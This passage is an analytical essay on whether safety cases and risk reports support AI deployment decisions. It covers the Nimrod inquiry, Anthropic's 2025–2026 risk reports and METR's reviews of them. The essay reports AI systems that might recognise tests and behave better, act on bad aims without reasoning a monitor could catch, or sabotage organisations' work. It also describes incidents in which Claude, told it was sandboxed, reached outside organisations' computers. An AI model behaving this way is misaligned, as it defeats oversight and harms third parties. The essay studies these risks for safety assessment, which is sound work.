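Rigour can also conflict with communication. *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation* says that the reasoning in an assurance case should come close to mathematical proof, though its premises may be uncertain, and that the case should also help people to understand, explore and challenge the argument. It proposes software that adapts one formal argument to both uses. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formal logic's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, partly because fewer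 people can read it. For example, a pump technician may be the only person who knows that a certain valve sticks in cold weather, but she can't object to a premise about the valve if it is written in symbols she can't read.

Length creates a similar problem. Safety cases for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers they should protect will ever read one. An inspector may need most of those pages. The obvious remedy is a short version for the workers, but then someone has to keep the two versions consistent.

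Some researchers want safety cases to serve further purposes. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York, proposes that safety cases for AI also cover privacy and fairness. This would make trade-offs explicit, for example when monitoring users for signs of misuse makes a system safer but less private. But reviewers already find it hard to judge safety claims, and they would also have to judge claims about privacy and fairness by different standards.

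### Why nobody knows whether they work

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on whether safety cases improve safety enough to justify their cost, and found very little. They work at York, where researchers developed much of the theory of safety cases, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They describe Rinehart and colleagues' study as the main work on the subject, but it relies on published literature, little of it systematic, and on practitioners' accounts of their own work. Reports of large projects that used safety cases are "little more than detailed anecdotes".

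Interviews can show whether engineers like safety cases, but they are weak evidence of whether safety cases work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports in-depth interviews with nine practitioners about the benefits they see. But Habli and colleagues point out that even in the worst case, writing a safety case would give engineers the impression that safety cases are valuable.

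Accident rates would be better evidence, but serious accidents are rare. Suppose a typical plant has one every 100 years, and safety cases halve the rate. If researchers followed 100 plants with safety cases and 100 without for ten years, they would expect five accidents in the first group and ten in the second. Even if safety cases had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. For the expected gap to reach two standard deviations, they would need about 240 plants in each group. They would also have to rule out other differences between the groups, such as richer companies being more likely to write safety cases.

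The main alternative to a safety case is a detailed rulebook, and the evidence for rulebooks is weak too. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, although software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record. So the lack of evidence for safety cases is no reason to replace them with rules. Habli and colleagues think the useful question is where, when and how one approach does better than the other, since money spent on a safety case is probably taken from other safety work.

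To answer it, they distinguish two kinds of theory. A variance theory relates one thing to another, for example by predicting that engineers who write safety cases are more aware of risks. A process theory explains how this happens. For example, the writer of a safety case might find a contradiction between two documents and tell a designer, who realises that the system is less safe than she thought and changes it. Researchers could watch for each of these steps over a few months, without waiting decades for accidents. They might find that the process often fails at the same step, for instance because designers ignore safety staff they consider junior or incompetent.

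Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, suggested hypotheses of a standard form, each stating that one kind of argument gives a particular person more of a particular benefit than an alternative would. Habli and colleagues object that this form omits the type of system and the setting. Parker's problem space for scientific models includes both, as the target and the circumstances, so applying her account would have revealed the same gap.

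Habli and colleagues sketch a study, not yet run, of aircraft software to show why the type of system matters. It would compare a safety case with a detailed list of hazards and with the documents that an aviation standard requires. They hypothesize that a clearer, more rigorous argument would make very little difference for the software that controls an ordinary plane's wheel brakes, but would eventually reduce incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. If they are right, studies of familiar machines would underestimate how much safety cases could do for AI. They also suggest that too much formality could hide uncertainties that are hard to express in logic, and AI has many of those.

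### Fourteen deaths and a finished safety case

A process theory can also explain how a safety case does harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. Habli and colleagues consider this criticism credible, though they reject some others, such as the complaint that people write safety cases only at the end of development.

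Confirmation bias can make evidence much weaker even if nobody lies. Suppose a safe system always passes a certain kind of test, and an unsafe one passes half the time. If a reviewer picks three such tests in advance, an unsafe system has a 12.5% chance of passing all three, so three passes favour safety eight to one. But if the developer runs ten tests, explains away each failure, and reports three of the passes, those passes are almost no evidence of safety, because an unsafe system would pass at least three of the ten about 95% of the time.

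The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had just refuelled in the air, and leaking fuel had reached an exposed pipe at about 400 degrees. The fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

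The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

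Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told nuclear engineers what had troubled him most about the Nimrod safety case. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks in it were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed a Nimrod. The safety case did not deal with the missing fire protection, although fuel and very hot pipes were close together.

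All this rested on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone, and since then the aircraft had aged and the RAF had begun using it much more heavily.

By the criteria in the table, the Nimrod safety case failed to make engineers find the flaw or to hand the risk to someone who would act on it. It was approved, however, so anyone who counted approval as success would have rated it highly until the day of the fire.

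Haddon-Cave investigated this safety case because the aircraft exploded, so we can't use his inquiry to estimate how often safety cases fail. It does show how one failed, and others had seen the same problems before. During his earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Lord Cullen heard that auditors tended "to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. A railway inspector told him that hiring outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

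Despite this, Haddon-Cave considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, and give front-line staff a major part in the work. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", as a reminder that the job is to manage risk rather than to assume safety. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, similarly thinks that a better process will help more than new notations or tools, and proposes a method in which the people writing the case look for ways the system may not be safe. This directly answers Leveson, though they still need time to look and a reason to report what they find.

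### Have AI researchers borrowed only the name?

Buhl et al. and Clymer et al. both supported their proposals for AI safety cases by pointing to other industries that use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this precedent supports the proposals only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods, and that developers have so far adopted little beyond the name and the basic idea.

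Feakins and colleagues think the main thing missing from work on AI safety cases is assurance through the whole life of a system. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. Most work on AI safety cases concerns the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. A safety case covering an AI system's whole life would also record earlier decisions, such as which texts about dangerous weapons the developer removed from the training data, or whether it considered the risks of a design whose reasoning people can't read.

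They are right about the emphasis, but they slightly overstate the gap. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system and that later researchers have proposed a safety case for the early stage of training, though they object that this splits up one connected process. Clymer and colleagues had also said that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training.

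A more serious difficulty is that the 2021 paper found only weak evidence for safety cases in the older industries. Habli co-wrote both that paper and this criticism. If nobody has shown that the full practice makes aircraft safer, AI developers can't be sure that copying more of it will make AI safer. The appeal to other industries therefore gives both sides less support than they need.

The engine comparison is also limited because AI developers can't work out from their training decisions what a system will do, whereas engineers can often work out from an engine's design how it will behave under stress. AI developers therefore have to rely heavily on testing the finished product. Even a complete record of sensible training decisions would be weak evidence that the system has no dangerous abilities.

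But earlier decisions might fill gaps left by tests. An AI system may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, and a developer who began looking for risks during training would have more evidence than the final test results. A developer's own staff may also use a system for months before its release, so a safety case that begins at release comes too late to prevent any harm the system does in that time. After release, users find new ways around the safeguards. These are good reasons for through-life assurance, regardless of what works for aircraft.

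Feakins and colleagues give a worked example with two dangers: an AI system that hides its real aims, and one that helps people to build weapons of mass destruction. For each, they sort the evidence into development, deployment and what happens afterwards. Their analysis of the weapons danger goes like this:

1. The developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge, because the training data is too large.
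2. It therefore trains the system on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, which works imperfectly.
3. It adds a further kind of training to catch harmful requests that still get through.
4. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Unlike a table of test scores, this record shows what the developer tried and who accepted the remaining risk, so it works well for assigning responsibility. But the Nimrod safety case listed risks too, and this kind of record doesn't help a regulator much until someone shows how often each measure fails against a determined attacker and what failure rate is low enough.

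### Should developers report risks instead of arguing for safety?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for shifting the emphasis away from safety cases. Like Leveson, he worries that researchers who have to argue that a system is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. He also expects that an AI company unable to make a good safety case would very probably carry on anyway, so its staff would be under pressure to write a bad one.

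He wants companies to publish risk reports instead. Each report would contain all the significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and dangers the evidence is too weak to rule out. It wouldn't have to include an estimate of how high the risk is. Outside experts with no financial stake would check the report and what the company had removed from the public version. Ideally, these experts would write the report themselves.

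Greenblatt also gives the case against his proposal. If developers have to argue for safety and fail, the natural conclusion is that they should stop. If they only have to report evidence of risk, they can avoid looking for it, and an empty report naturally suggests that they may go ahead. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he doubts that a poor safety case would alarm anyone enough to prompt strong action, and he thinks clear evidence of danger might. He would still have developers admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and he might include a safety case in the risk report for critics to attack.

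A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog doubted that the change would matter much, because researchers unwilling to write about extreme dangers in a safety case won't do so under a new title either. The Nimrod inquiry gives this some support, since Haddon-Cave proposed a similar change of name but put much of his effort into changing who does the work. (The Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.) *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the first risk report under Anthropic's current policy runs to 104 pages, so a new format doesn't guarantee brevity either. But Greenblatt's proposal is more than a new title, because outsiders would have access to the evidence and could complain publicly about what was missing.

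Feakins and colleagues think his criticism applies to AI safety cases as people now write them, but not to traditional ones, whose writers should collect evidence about risk throughout development. Traditional practice doesn't always meet that ideal. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case worked within the traditional system and still started from the belief that the aircraft was safe.

Another reader pointed out that the comparison would look very different if someone evaluated safety cases and could restrict a company's work when its safety was questionable. Whether such a regulator exists seems to be the deciding factor. A regulator with that power can put the burden of proof on the developer, and a safety case suits that purpose. Without one, a company can write a poor safety case and release the system anyway, and the public learns more from a report of the evidence. Greenblatt's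 argument depends largely on his prediction that companies would carry on regardless.

Experts disagree about how much effort to spend on safety cases. One writer asked researchers for their views by email, got two replies, and added opinions from published work, so the result was a collection of arguments more than a poll. An anonymous expert thought that developers who want to release potentially unsafe systems should have to explain why those systems are safe enough. Buck Shlegeris thought that researchers pay too much attention to situations in which companies or governments would accept costly safety measures.

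Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, now prefers risk reports in the near term, because safety cases take more work and restrict developers more, which makes them harder to adopt politically. He still expects safety cases to be valuable, mostly because they make researchers think more clearly. Working on them led him to consider that one copy of an AI system might turn hostile and persuade the other copies to join it, a fault too rare to show up in tests. Developers might guard against this by using a mix of systems that are unlikely to share the same fault.

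Arguing for safety led Clymer to notice a new danger, which is the opposite of what Greenblatt predicts. But Clymer was working on safety cases in general and had no product waiting for approval. Both effects could be real, and which one occurs could depend on what the writer stands to lose.

Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same AI system with ten hidden faults, and asking half of the teams to argue that it is safe and the other half to write risk reports giving the strongest evidence on both sides. If Greenblatt is right, the teams writing risk reports should find more of the faults, but there should be little difference if the commenter on his blog is right. To simulate commercial pressure, the researchers could also promise some teams in each half a bonus if a reviewer approves the system, and the bonus might affect the results more than the kind of document does.

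## When is a safety case good enough for a decision to deploy?

A company or regulator deciding whether to release an AI system has to judge whether its risk is below the highest level they will accept. A safety case is good enough if it leads them to the right answer. They don't need to know exactly how large the risk is, or how it ranks against other dangers.

The acceptable level can come from a simple comparison. Call the value of releasing the system B, the cost of a catastrophe L, and the probability that the release causes one p. On average the release gains

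B − p × L,

which is positive only if p is below B/L. If the system would be worth $1 billion over the next year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the limit is 0.1%. (Many people would refuse to put a price on human extinction. They can set the limit some other way, and the rest of the reasoning stays the same.)

Suppose the limit on the probability is 0.1%. If a safety case puts the probability between 0.01% and 0.05%, the decision-maker can conclude that the system is within the limit, because even the highest figure is only half of it. With a range of 0.02% to 0.5%, the decision-maker can't tell whether the system is within the limit, because the probability could be far below it or five times as high.

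The second estimate may still be useful for deciding what to do next. If the truth is equally likely to lie at either end of the range, releasing the system now would lose $1.6 billion on average. A month of testing that revealed which end is correct would use up a twelfth of the year's benefit, but half the time it would lead to a release worth about $720 million. The testing is therefore worth about $360 million, minus the cost of running it.

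### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A best guess below the limit is not enough. Take a safety case that puts the risk at 0.05%, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument has a hole in it, in which case the risk is really 2%. The overall probability is

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.245%,

which is more than twice the limit. Most of the danger comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

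In 2007, the software reliability researchers Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright worked out the most pessimistic version of this sum. Suppose a reviewer is 1 − x confident that the risk is at most y, and knows nothing about how large it is otherwise. The probability of disaster could then be as high as

x + (1 − x) × y.

A reviewer who is 99% confident that the risk is at most 0.01% can only bound the overall risk at 1.01%, ten times the 0.1% limit. Getting below the limit would take about 99.91% confidence, which nobody could honestly have in an argument about a new AI system.

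Adding a second line of defence helps much more than refining the first. If the developer can show that the risk would be at most 2% even if the main argument failed, for example because it is releasing the system to a few customers and can withdraw it, the same 99% confidence gives a total risk of only 0.03%. This holds only if the two arguments don't share a weak point.

Engineers have proposed several other ways of stating confidence in a safety case. One is to estimate a probability for each claim and combine them. If an argument needs eight claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is 66% if they are independent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, depending on how the claims are related. Another is to count how many of the known objections the developer has answered, such as seven out of nine. This is easy to check, but it counts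 a trivial objection the same as a fatal one.

In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found that supporters of a method usually backed it with an example that gave a plausible result rather than with an experiment, and they constructed other examples that gave implausible results. For now, these calculations are better for finding the most doubtful claim than for certifying the whole argument.

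Strictly speaking, the rule requires only an average over everything that might be true, and an upper bound is more demanding. The upper bound is still worth requiring because the developer usually writes the safety case and profits from the release, nobody can calculate the average reliably, and the developer can reverse a delay but not a catastrophe. However, a strict bound will also hold back some safe systems.

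### What else the decision needs

An upper bound on the total risk has to cover every way the harm could happen. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and a developer identifies eight pathways and shows that each has at most a 0.01% chance of leading to catastrophe. Together they add up to at most 0.08%, which leaves 0.02% for everything nobody has thought of. A model used to set priorities can leave out a minor pathway and still serve its purpose, but in a safety case several minor omissions could put the total risk over the limit.

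Someone also has to look for reasons the argument might fail, and people who don't stand to gain from approval have to check it. Both steps help meet a further requirement, that the assessment would probably have reached a different conclusion if the system were dangerous.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and the assessment passes 95% of safe systems but also 60% of dangerous ones. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to 6.6%. If the assessment passed just 5% of dangerous systems, the chance would fall to 0.6%. The reviewer can't distinguish these cases from the pass alone, so a safety case has to include evidence about what the assessment would miss.

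### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's risk reports are some of the fullest arguments to check these requirements against. Bowman and colleagues meant the October 2025 pilot report to be roughly the "affirmative case" that the company's policy then required for more dangerous future systems. It is therefore fair to ask whether such a report could support a decision to deploy, even though they did not argue in the pilot that the risk was below a level fixed in advance.

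The pilot dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues made three general claims about the system: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They did not think these claims were enough on their own, so they also examined nine pathways to catastrophe. In one, the system leaves flaws in code for a later AI system to exploit. In another, it corrupts the data that Anthropic will use to train its successors.

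In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR graded each claim on its evidence, its reasoning, and whether METR agreed with it. METR agreed with the conclusion and with the claims about all nine pathways, but only "mostly" with the second and third general claims. It thought Opus 4 could act on bad aims almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to catch. It also objected to some of the evidence as weak. For example, Anthropic had cited how easy the model was to trick as a sign that it was bad at complex tasks, but METR thought the two were barely related.

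METR's review improved the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. One of the remaining minor issues matters a great deal for deployment. METR wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Without this, a reader can't tell whether any result would have led the company to conclude otherwise.

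Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covered four threat models:

| Threat model | What could happen | Rating in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | An AI system with access to an organisation's computers tampers with its work or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up science so much that it upsets the balance of power, or helps AI systems with dangerous goals | Very low |
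| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources use AI to get them | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-equipped teams use AI to make something far worse than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

"Very low" is too vague to compare with a limit of 0.1%. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things such as developing safety practices and informing the world about AI. This test has the same form as the rule above, but Anthropic judged both sides itself and didn't quantify either.

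The answer also depends on which risk goes into the comparison. Anthropic assesses both the risk its systems add to the existing risk from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar systems and practices. The added risk can be tiny even when the risk in the second case is unacceptable. For example, if five companies release equally dangerous systems, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little.

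### Why the ratings rose

Later reports soon superseded February's ratings. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) presented a separate argument for a new system, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered systems up to 15 July, including Model 2, a more capable system that only its own staff used. Anthropic renamed the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised its rating from very low to low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its AI systems had attacked real organisations during tests.

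The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose too. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for dangerous requests. The gap apparently already existed when the company gave its February rating. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for automated research from very low in February to low, partly because its AI systems had become too capable for its best tests.

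The rises therefore partly reflect what Anthropic learned about dangers that already existed. The attacks on real organisations are an example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude then got into outside organisations' computer systems.

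Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the system the February report focused on. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other case as serious.

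That is a much stronger search, and its result deserves more weight. But for half a year, people assessing Opus 4.6 could have said in good faith that they knew of no such incident. How much this should have reassured them depended on how hard anyone had looked.

### Right about the risk, but would the method notice danger?

In each of its 2026 reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low, but it relied partly on evidence from outside the report under review or doubted that the report's argument was good enough.

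METR agreed with Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR doubted that Anthropic's tests of the system's behaviour were sensitive enough, because the system might recognise a test and behave better. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the system for weeks without a major incident.

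Evidence from weeks of public use comes too late for a decision to deploy, so the decision-maker has only the weaker argument. A company could get some of this evidence in time by releasing a system in stages, but the first stage would still need its own justification.

The February section on automated research had worse problems. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff who used the system, and METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". There was a gap in coverage too, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly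 reported that the system had automated research in any important field.

By August, Anthropic's argument about misalignment had become much more systematic. It rested on eight main claims, each with a stated strength, and several had long lists of supporting claims. The first was that the AI systems were unlikely to be good at acting covertly. This claim is important because if a system could hide its misbehaviour, finding none would be weak evidence of good behaviour. The seventh was that the list of threats was sufficient, so critics could challenge its coverage directly. Anthropic also listed ways it might be wrong, including that its systems might recognise tests more often than it believed.

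Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the systems were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or its success in training them to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

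METR's findings closely match Parker's two kinds of adequacy, though METR does not use her terms. If the risk was low, the August report was adequate in that instance, because someone who relied on it reached the right conclusion. Nobody has shown that it is adequate in its context of use, in which Anthropic will apply similar methods to a series of new systems, some of which may be dangerous. The main reason for METR's agreement also gets weaker as systems become more capable.

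The purpose of a safety assessment is to catch unsafe systems, so when we apply Parker's definition, the goal has to include catching them as a condition, as Parker allows. Without that condition, a useless method might pass as "very likely" to succeed. If 95 out of 100 systems are safe, a company that rated every one "low" without looking would be right 95% of the time. A long run of correct "low" ratings therefore shows very little about whether a method is adequate, because the useless method would have the same record.

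Developers can test a method for detecting dangerous AI systems by training some systems to misbehave secretly, mixing them with ordinary ones, and asking assessors who don't know which is which to find them. If the assessors caught all of 29 altered systems, the chance of missing another like them would probably be below 10%. Anthropic's August report draws on experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, but concludes from it only that hidden and widespread misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". This caution seems right, because the test is indirect and planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

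### What independent reviewers can see and publish

METR had more access in some of these reviews than in others. Jurkovic and colleagues describe theirs as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and they did not change any conclusions before publishing. Still, a reader can rely on a favourable review more if the company could not have stopped an unfavourable one. (Anthropic also included a review by Claude in its August report. Claude may well catch slips in the argument, but it can hardly count as independent.)

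A second team at METR had access to much more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's systems as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic had judged, with less confidence than before, that its systems had not reached that threshold.

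The same evidence was therefore good enough for one question but not for the other. A rough estimate of how much AI speeds up research can show that catastrophe is unlikely if the danger begins only at a much greater speed-up, but it can't show whether the speed-up is slightly below or above two. A developer that must act when the speed-up crosses a threshold needs its most precise evidence near that threshold, which is also when its older tests tend to stop working.

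Greater access also made it harder for METR to show its evidence. METR had found the redactions in the pilot small and reasonable. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and how much its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But they can't check METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

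Ajeya Cotra of METR argues against relying on trust in this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that AI companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, rather than mainly audit the companies' arguments. Other scientists could then judge the investigators too, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

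Her proposal would improve later decisions more than the next one. A regulator who must decide this month can't wait for a scientific debate, and may have to trust a reviewer who has seen all the evidence. Publishing that evidence afterwards would show whether the reviewer deserved that trust.

Reviews also have to arrive before the decision they are meant to inform. METR published its view of the July systems in October and November, long after Anthropic had started using them. The review could help Anthropic write a better report next time, but it was too late to affect the decision to use those systems.

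### Setting a threshold in advance

A developer or regulator can decide beforehand which test results would mean the risk is too high, so that they don't have to assess every new system from scratch. One way to do this is with a Bayesian network, the kind of cause-and-effect diagram that Jackson and colleagues compared with SaferAI's approach. Each item in the diagram has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

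A very small network for the attack on the water company might have three causes. The AI system's score on hacking exercises is a clue to whether it is truly capable of helping an amateur. The developer's safeguards either hold or fail. If the system is capable and the safeguards fail, the release adds 2% to the yearly chance of a disaster, and otherwise it adds nothing. With these invented numbers, the added risk is

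chance that the system is capable × chance that the safeguards fail × 2%.

| Score on the exercises | Chance that the system is capable | Added risk if safeguards fail 10% of the time | Added risk if they fail 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 5% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Middle | 30% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| High | 90% | 0.18% | 0.36% |

To set the threshold, the regulator works back from the acceptable risk to a score. With a risk limit of 0.1% and safeguards that fail 10% of the time, systems with low and middle scores may be deployed. If the safeguards fail 20% of the time, only systems with low scores may be. So the right threshold for a test depends on facts the test doesn't measure. If the safeguards didn't work at all, even a system with a low score would reach the limit.

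The regulator can also update the network when new evidence arrives. Say a red team gets a system with a middle score to complete a task that 80% of capable systems and 10% of incapable ones can do. The chance that the system is capable rises from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%,

and with the better safeguards the added risk rises from 0.06% to about 0.15%. The system is now over the limit, although its score hasn't changed.

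Jackson and colleagues count these two features, explicit causes and a rule for updating, as the method's main strengths. Its weakness is the number of probabilities it needs. An event with two direct causes, each either present or absent, needs four probabilities, and an event with ten needs 1,024. Experts find it hard to give reliable figures for even a few. The threshold in the table also depends on the 2% figure, which in a real case would probably be a guess. A regulator should therefore check how much the threshold moves when the guesses change, and set it at the cautious end of that range.

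### What the law requires

European and Californian law both require the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, but neither fixes how likely a catastrophe may be.

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the *AI Act*. Signatories agree to identify large-scale risks, model how they could lead to harm, and estimate their probability and severity. They also agree to write down in advance how much risk they will accept, with a safety margin, and to go ahead only if the risk meets that standard. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on each system and usually must let independent evaluators test it.

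This comes close to requiring a safety case. But as Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling without defining them, and experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. The developer also chooses its own standard of acceptable risk, although it has to justify it.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new system, they must publish a summary of their assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California summaries of the risks from systems they use internally, report serious safety incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

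SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In terms of the decision rule, the law sets a minimum for L but no maximum for p. Before releasing a system, a developer doesn't have to estimate the risk by any particular method or show that it is below any particular level.

Developers therefore still decide for themselves how to respond to a bad assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the company's current policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

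Giving a company flexibility in how it responds to a safety case has some value while the methods are this immature, since a company that had to stop whenever a poor test gave an alarming result would often stop unnecessarily. But that flexibility also makes the safety case less useful for deciding whether to deploy, because the company may go ahead even when a reviewer correctly finds the risk too high.

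## Who chooses the purpose, and can that choice excuse a bad model?

A company that decides for itself how to respond to a safety case usually also decides what the safety case is for, and it could choose a purpose that the safety case already serves. Outside analysts can do the same with their threat models. So a critic can fairly ask whether judging models by their purpose lets every author excuse a bad model.

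### "It was only meant as an illustration"

Suppose an analyst forecasts ten AI-assisted attacks on water companies next year, and there are none. The analyst then says the forecast was only meant to illustrate how such attacks could work. Almost any model is good for something if its author can choose the purpose afterwards. If a poor model has a 30% chance of serving any one purpose by luck, and its author can choose from five independent purposes, it has an 83% chance of serving at least one (1 − 0.7⁵).

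Parker advises looking for an easier purpose when the evidence is unclear. This is sensible before anyone relies on the model, because users then know how little they can learn from it. But switching to an easier purpose after the forecast fails does not excuse the model, because the official who believed the forecast has already spent the money.

A more respectable version of the excuse concerns COVID-19 models, some of which predicted badly. *Performative paternalism* discusses an argument by van Basshuysen and colleagues that bad predictions need not count against the models if they helped to reduce infections, as the public wanted. Changing people's behaviour could even be one of a model's purposes. They compare the modeller to a doctor who warns a patient that an unhealthy way of life could be fatal. The doctor may not know whether the patient will change, but can still say what is likely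 to happen in either case.

The doctor's warning is justified because there is good evidence for it. Suppose a pandemic model predicts 100,000 deaths if nobody changes their behaviour. People then stay at home, and 20,000 die. The warning may have saved 80,000 lives, or the model may have exaggerated the danger fivefold. People would have stayed at home in either case, so a false alarm can serve the purpose of changing behaviour as well as a true one. To rule out false alarms, the modeller has to add the condition that the forecast of what would happen without a change was sound.

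The remedy is to write down the purpose, the users and the conditions for success before anyone knows the result. Some modellers in medicine already do part of this. *Building confidence in quantitative systems pharmacology models*, a guide to designing such models, recommends a structured argument, much like a safety case, with the purpose as its top claim and an argument that the model is fit for it. Its example is a model of leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. The model's stated purpose is to explore the effects of one molecule in the immune system.

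A threat model needs a fuller statement. The analysts advising the official who divides a cyber defence budget might write this:

| What to state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose and user | Help a generalist official rank water companies, hospitals and local councils by expected loss from AI-assisted attacks |
| Period and assumptions | Next year; defences stay as they are; attackers can use any AI system available in January |
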